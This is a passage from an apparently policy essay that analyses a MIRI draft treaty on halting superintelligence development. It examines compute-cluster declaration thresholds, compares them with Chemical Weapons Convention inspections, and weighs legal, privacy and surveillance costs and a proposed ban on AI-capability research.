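M is the size of the largest cluster, taken as one million H100-equivalents. The exponent α describes how quickly clusters become rarer as they get larger. If α is 1, a tenfold increase in size makes clusters ten times rarer, and if it is 0.7, five times rarer. C is chosen so that all clusters above sixteen chips total 20 million H100-equivalents. Both values of α are guesses, as are the types of owner in the last column.

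| Threshold in H100-equivalents | Clusters if α = 0.7 | Clusters if α = 1 | Owners likely to be covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 36 | 16 | The largest cloud and AI companies |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 1,800 | Smaller cloud companies, national computing centres, rich start-ups |
| 100 | 5,600 | 18,000 | Large universities, more start-ups, perhaps some research hospitals |
| 16 | 20,000 | 110,000 | Single laboratories, small companies, hospitals that train their own models |

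The lower exponent seems more realistic. Scher and colleagues write that relatively few facilities hold the vast majority of AI chips, whereas an exponent of 1 would put more than a third of them in clusters below 1,000. The figures could still be off by several times, and companies have bought many more chips since the end of 2025. Epoch AI also compares most chips by their 8-bit speed, so its totals would differ somewhat if it used 16-bit speed.

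If α is 0.7, lowering the threshold from 1,000 to 16 multiplies the number of declared clusters by 18 but adds only about 9% of the world's AI computing. This is a poor trade if the aim is to account for most of the chips. It makes more sense for the MIRI draft, which is meant to stop anyone from doing dangerous work on a few of them.

The number of owners also understates how many people the monitoring affects. Inspectors could examine the work of a hospital that rents eight chips from Amazon even if the threshold were 100,000 chips, because the hospital is using a very large data centre, while a hospital with eight chips in its basement would escape monitoring under every proposal. Lowering the threshold therefore makes little difference to people who rent and mostly affects those who own their machines, some of whom bought them to keep their data to themselves.

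### Chemical plants as a precedent

Governments have some experience inspecting many ordinary businesses under a treaty. Scher and colleagues cite the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent for Article V because it required countries to declare 97 facilities for producing chemical weapons. According to UNIDIR (2026), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, fourteen countries declared them. They destroyed 74 of the facilities and converted the other 23 to peaceful uses.

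A university's chip cluster is more like a chemical plant that handles a dangerous ingredient for a legitimate purpose than like a weapons factory. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers such plants too, and sorts chemicals into three schedules. According to the UK government's annual report on the convention, Schedule 1 includes nerve and blister agents, which have very few peaceful uses, while industry often makes Schedule 3 chemicals in large quantities.

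Plants may handle larger amounts of less dangerous chemicals without declaring them. For Schedule 2, the convention's Verification Annex sets the threshold at 1 kilogram a year for the incapacitating agent BZ, 100 kilograms for the other toxic chemicals and 1 tonne for ingredients for chemical weapons. The threshold is 30 tonnes for Schedule 3 and 200 tonnes for most other organic chemicals. Routine inspections of Schedule 2 plants begin only at ten times the declaration quantity. DESNZ, the ministry that administers the convention in the UK, confirms that most but not all declared sites are open to inspection.

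The most recent worldwide count of declared sites comes from China's 2016 report on its own compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention, *中国履行《禁止化学武器公约》报告(2016)*, which gives 5,220 industrial facilities in 82 countries. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the convention, inspected 241 industrial facilities that year. At that rate, the average site would be inspected about once every 22 years. OPCW (2018) also counted 82 countries with declarable facilities at the end of 2017, so the number of facilities had probably not changed much by then.

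Inspectors spend more time at more dangerous sites. OPCW (2025) reports 200 industry inspections in 2024, totaling 2,223 inspector-days. The eleven visits to Schedule 1 facilities took about 21 inspector-days each, while the 137 visits to plants making unscheduled chemicals took about eight each.

Judging by these figures, an agency could probably manage a threshold of about 100 H100-equivalents if it inspected as lightly as the OPCW does. With the lower exponent, there would be about 5,600 clusters above that size, close to the number of declared chemical sites. At a threshold of 16, there would be 20,000. Visiting each of them once a year, at the OPCW's average of 11 inspector-days, would take about 220,000 inspector-days, or a hundred times the OPCW's industry effort in 2024. Moving small clusters into shared buildings would cut that figure considerably, but only by shifting much of the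 burden to the owners.

The comparison also fails in other ways. Chemical plants do not move, and they operate without permanent monitors. A separate OPCW (2025) notice gives the deadline for declaring past activities as 90 days after the end of each year, whereas the MIRI draft requires a new register every 90 days. A tonne of a given ingredient makes about as much poison now as it did in 1997, so the threshold quantities can stay the same for decades, but a chip limit has to fall if training methods keep improving. An inspector who samples a tank learns what is in it, while someone who monitors a chip may see medical records, unpublished research or a company's source code.

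The most useful idea in the convention is probably to set a lower threshold for declaration than for inspection. An AI agreement could require a short annual declaration from owners of more than sixteen H100s and begin inspections at 160 or even 1,000. The MIRI draft allows monitoring to vary with how likely a cluster is to be used for AI and how sensitive it is for national security, but even a cluster of seventeen chips would have to go into a declared facility. With separate thresholds, an authority would miss a good deal of activity in small clusters, but it would know where the chips were if it later had reason to look.

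### Searches

Foreign inspectors would rarely visit a small company. Under Article X, the United States and China would both have to agree to each challenge inspection, and any one country could face at most 20 a year. The inspected country would have 24 hours to open the site, and meanwhile officials could search people and vehicles leaving it. National authorities would do most of the searching for small clusters.

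In the United States, the Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches, so officials generally need a warrant unless the owner consents or the industry is closely regulated. The drafters point out that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission already keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant, and that American meat companies can't slaughter animals unless government inspectors are on site.

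Both examples show that permanent inspectors in private businesses are legally possible. The comparison with a power plant works well for a data centre with 100,000 chips. It is much weaker for a statistics department that has bought three servers, because people who buy servers don't expect to enter a closely regulated trade. A government could change that expectation by announcing the rule well before it takes effect, but not for people who already own the hardware.

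### Trade secrets and private data

Anyone who wants to use more than 10^22 FLOP to train a model would have to show the technical body all the training code and data. Sixteen H100s can do that much computing in about a week, so this would affect many small projects. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be present and approve the run in writing. They would also check that the run used only permitted methods.

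As safeguards, Scher and colleagues would bar inspectors from taking away data or storage devices, require the technical body to log access to sensitive material, and let facilities that matter for national security rely more on automated checks. The technical body could presume approval, or even allow larger runs, for medical technology and other uses it considers safe. A hospital might therefore be able to train a diagnostic model without much delay, though inspectors could still ask to see patients' records.

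Article X undermines these protections by requiring the technical body to give the United States and China everything it receives or produces, including registers, monitoring data and inspection results, and forbidding it to filter or withhold anything. If a French start-up declared its cluster, the information would go to the governments of the two countries where its strongest competitors are based. The OPCW is far more discreet. Its report on 2024 still refers to one of the eight countries that declared chemical weapons as "a State Party", because that country asked for its name to be protected.

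The drafters concede that verification could leak sensitive information, but argue that racing towards superintelligence is more dangerous. Even if they are right, the agreement could require less disclosure. The United States and China need enough information to trust that nobody is cheating, but they don't obviously need the source code of every small company covered by the agreement. Other countries would find it easier to accept a technical body that reported only violations and totals. But perhaps neither the United States nor China would trust that body to do the checking alone, which is presumably why the drafters chose full disclosure.

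### Property and compensation

The drafters suggest that the American government could move the chips under its power to take private property for public purposes. The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment would then require it to compensate the owners. Governments could also buy chips, or offer cheap electricity to owners who move them voluntarily. Scher and colleagues would also have governments buy broken chips, at a lower price, so that nobody repairs them in secret.

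The purchases look affordable. If α is 0.7, clusters of 16 to 1,000 H100-equivalents contain chips equivalent to about 1.9 million H100s. Buying them at MIRI's price of $31,000 per H100 would cost about $58 billion, roughly eight times the $7 billion that Pilz and colleagues estimate for the hardware in Colossus. Newer chips give more speed per dollar, so the actual cost might be lower.

Lost business is harder to compensate. Chips lose much of their value when their owner may keep them but may no longer train large models on them, and American courts are far less willing to order compensation when a rule only restricts how people use their property. Most of that loss would come from the ban on large training runs and would fall on companies that every threshold would cover. Small owners would lose less money, but they would lose control of their machines, which is hard to price.

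### State surveillance

Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse a system that centralizes AI hardware, monitors training and tracks researchers. They argue mainly that the alternative is worse, because if a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, between one and ten people might control the world's most powerful technology with little public oversight. They add that the American government already carries out extensive surveillance, and that international control, narrow legal powers and openness could limit the abuse.

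This is a serious argument for anyone who expects superintelligence fairly soon. But it doesn't help decide whether the threshold should be 16 or 1,000, since either might prevent the outcome they fear. The promise of international control is also weak at the start, when the Executive Council would consist only of the United States and China. In a country that jails its critics, the police could use a register of everyone with independent computing power for purposes unrelated to AI. A lower threshold would put more newspapers, universities and private groups on that register.

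If training methods keep improving threefold a year, ordinary home computers will eventually be powerful enough to be dangerous. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those computers, and write that it is "certainly not morally desirable to do so". Their agreement therefore can't keep lowering the threshold indefinitely, so it has to stop training methods from improving.

### The research ban

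Article VIII restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also covers research on training across scattered sites and on better AI chips and ways to manufacture them. Applied work such as drug discovery or climate modeling would remain legal unless it made AI more capable in general. The technical body would sort restricted research into "controlled" research, which governments monitor, and "prohibited" research, which nobody may carry out, fund, teach or publish.

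Each country would need an agency that stays in contact with researchers in nearby fields and punishes violations. The draft also lists several international checks:

- American and Chinese officials could interview researchers who used to work on restricted subjects, with someone from the researcher's own government present.
- The technical body could keep track of where those researchers work.
- Auditors from the two countries could sit inside high-risk organizations, such as former AI companies.
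- Whistleblowers would get protection from retaliation and, if they needed it, asylum for themselves and their families. Confidentiality agreements could not stop them from reporting a violation.

The draft adds a whitelist of permitted techniques, and any training run above 10^22 FLOP may use only those. An unfamiliar method in the code would be evidence of forbidden research. Even if nobody caught the inventor, a law-abiding company could not use the invention in a monitored run, which would remove much of the commercial reason for inventing it.

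The whitelist is the least intrusive part of the scheme, because inspectors would already be reading the code. But it does nothing about training on undeclared chips, where a cheater can use any method, so the interviews and audits have to address that training.

### Whether the ban intrudes less

A ban could involve fairly few people. Scher and colleagues counted 2,708 named contributors to six leading models and estimated that about 5,000 researchers work at the top AI companies. Only a few hundred of them may be essential. The leading AI conferences attract about 70,000 people, but many of them work on applications that would remain legal. A ban focused on these groups would affect about as many people as there are clusters above a sixteen-chip threshold.

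The research ban is much more severe for each person affected, though. The owner of a covered cluster has to accept monitors and loses some control over a machine. A researcher could lose a career, face questions from a foreign government and go to prison for publishing an idea. Even teaching a prohibited method to students would break the rules. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" but defend it as necessary.

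The American precedents for restricting technical knowledge are not very reassuring. Since 1946, US law has treated certain information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. In 1979 the government sued to stop a magazine from publishing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether the rule violated freedom of speech. The United States also controlled encryption as a military technology until 1996. AI methods are more like encryption than nuclear weapons, because many people know them and use them for ordinary work.

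The draft cites two gentler precedents. In 1975, biologists meeting at Asilomar in California voluntarily agreed not to do certain dangerous DNA experiments. From 1994, an international centre kept former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs. Paying a few thousand AI researchers to do something else would be far less intrusive than threatening them, and would cost little compared with buying chips. It would not deter someone who badly wanted to continue, but most researchers probably want a legal job and a good salary.

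The research ban would also be hard to enforce by monitoring hardware. Barnett found that about half of the innovations he studied would have been possible with eight H100s or fewer, so inspectors couldn't rely on cluster size to reveal forbidden research. They would need to know what people were working on. Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers with ordinary hardware might escape notice.

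On balance, the ban intrudes less than a threshold that keeps falling, which would eventually bring inspectors to people's homes. It intrudes more than a fixed threshold of sixteen chips, at least for the researchers concerned. The MIRI draft includes both the ban and the sixteen-chip threshold, so a small university laboratory could have its servers moved to another building and its staff interviewed. A government that trusted the ban could spare many such laboratories by raising the threshold to 100 or 1,000 chips, but one that didn't would have to keep the threshold low and watch the researchers as well.
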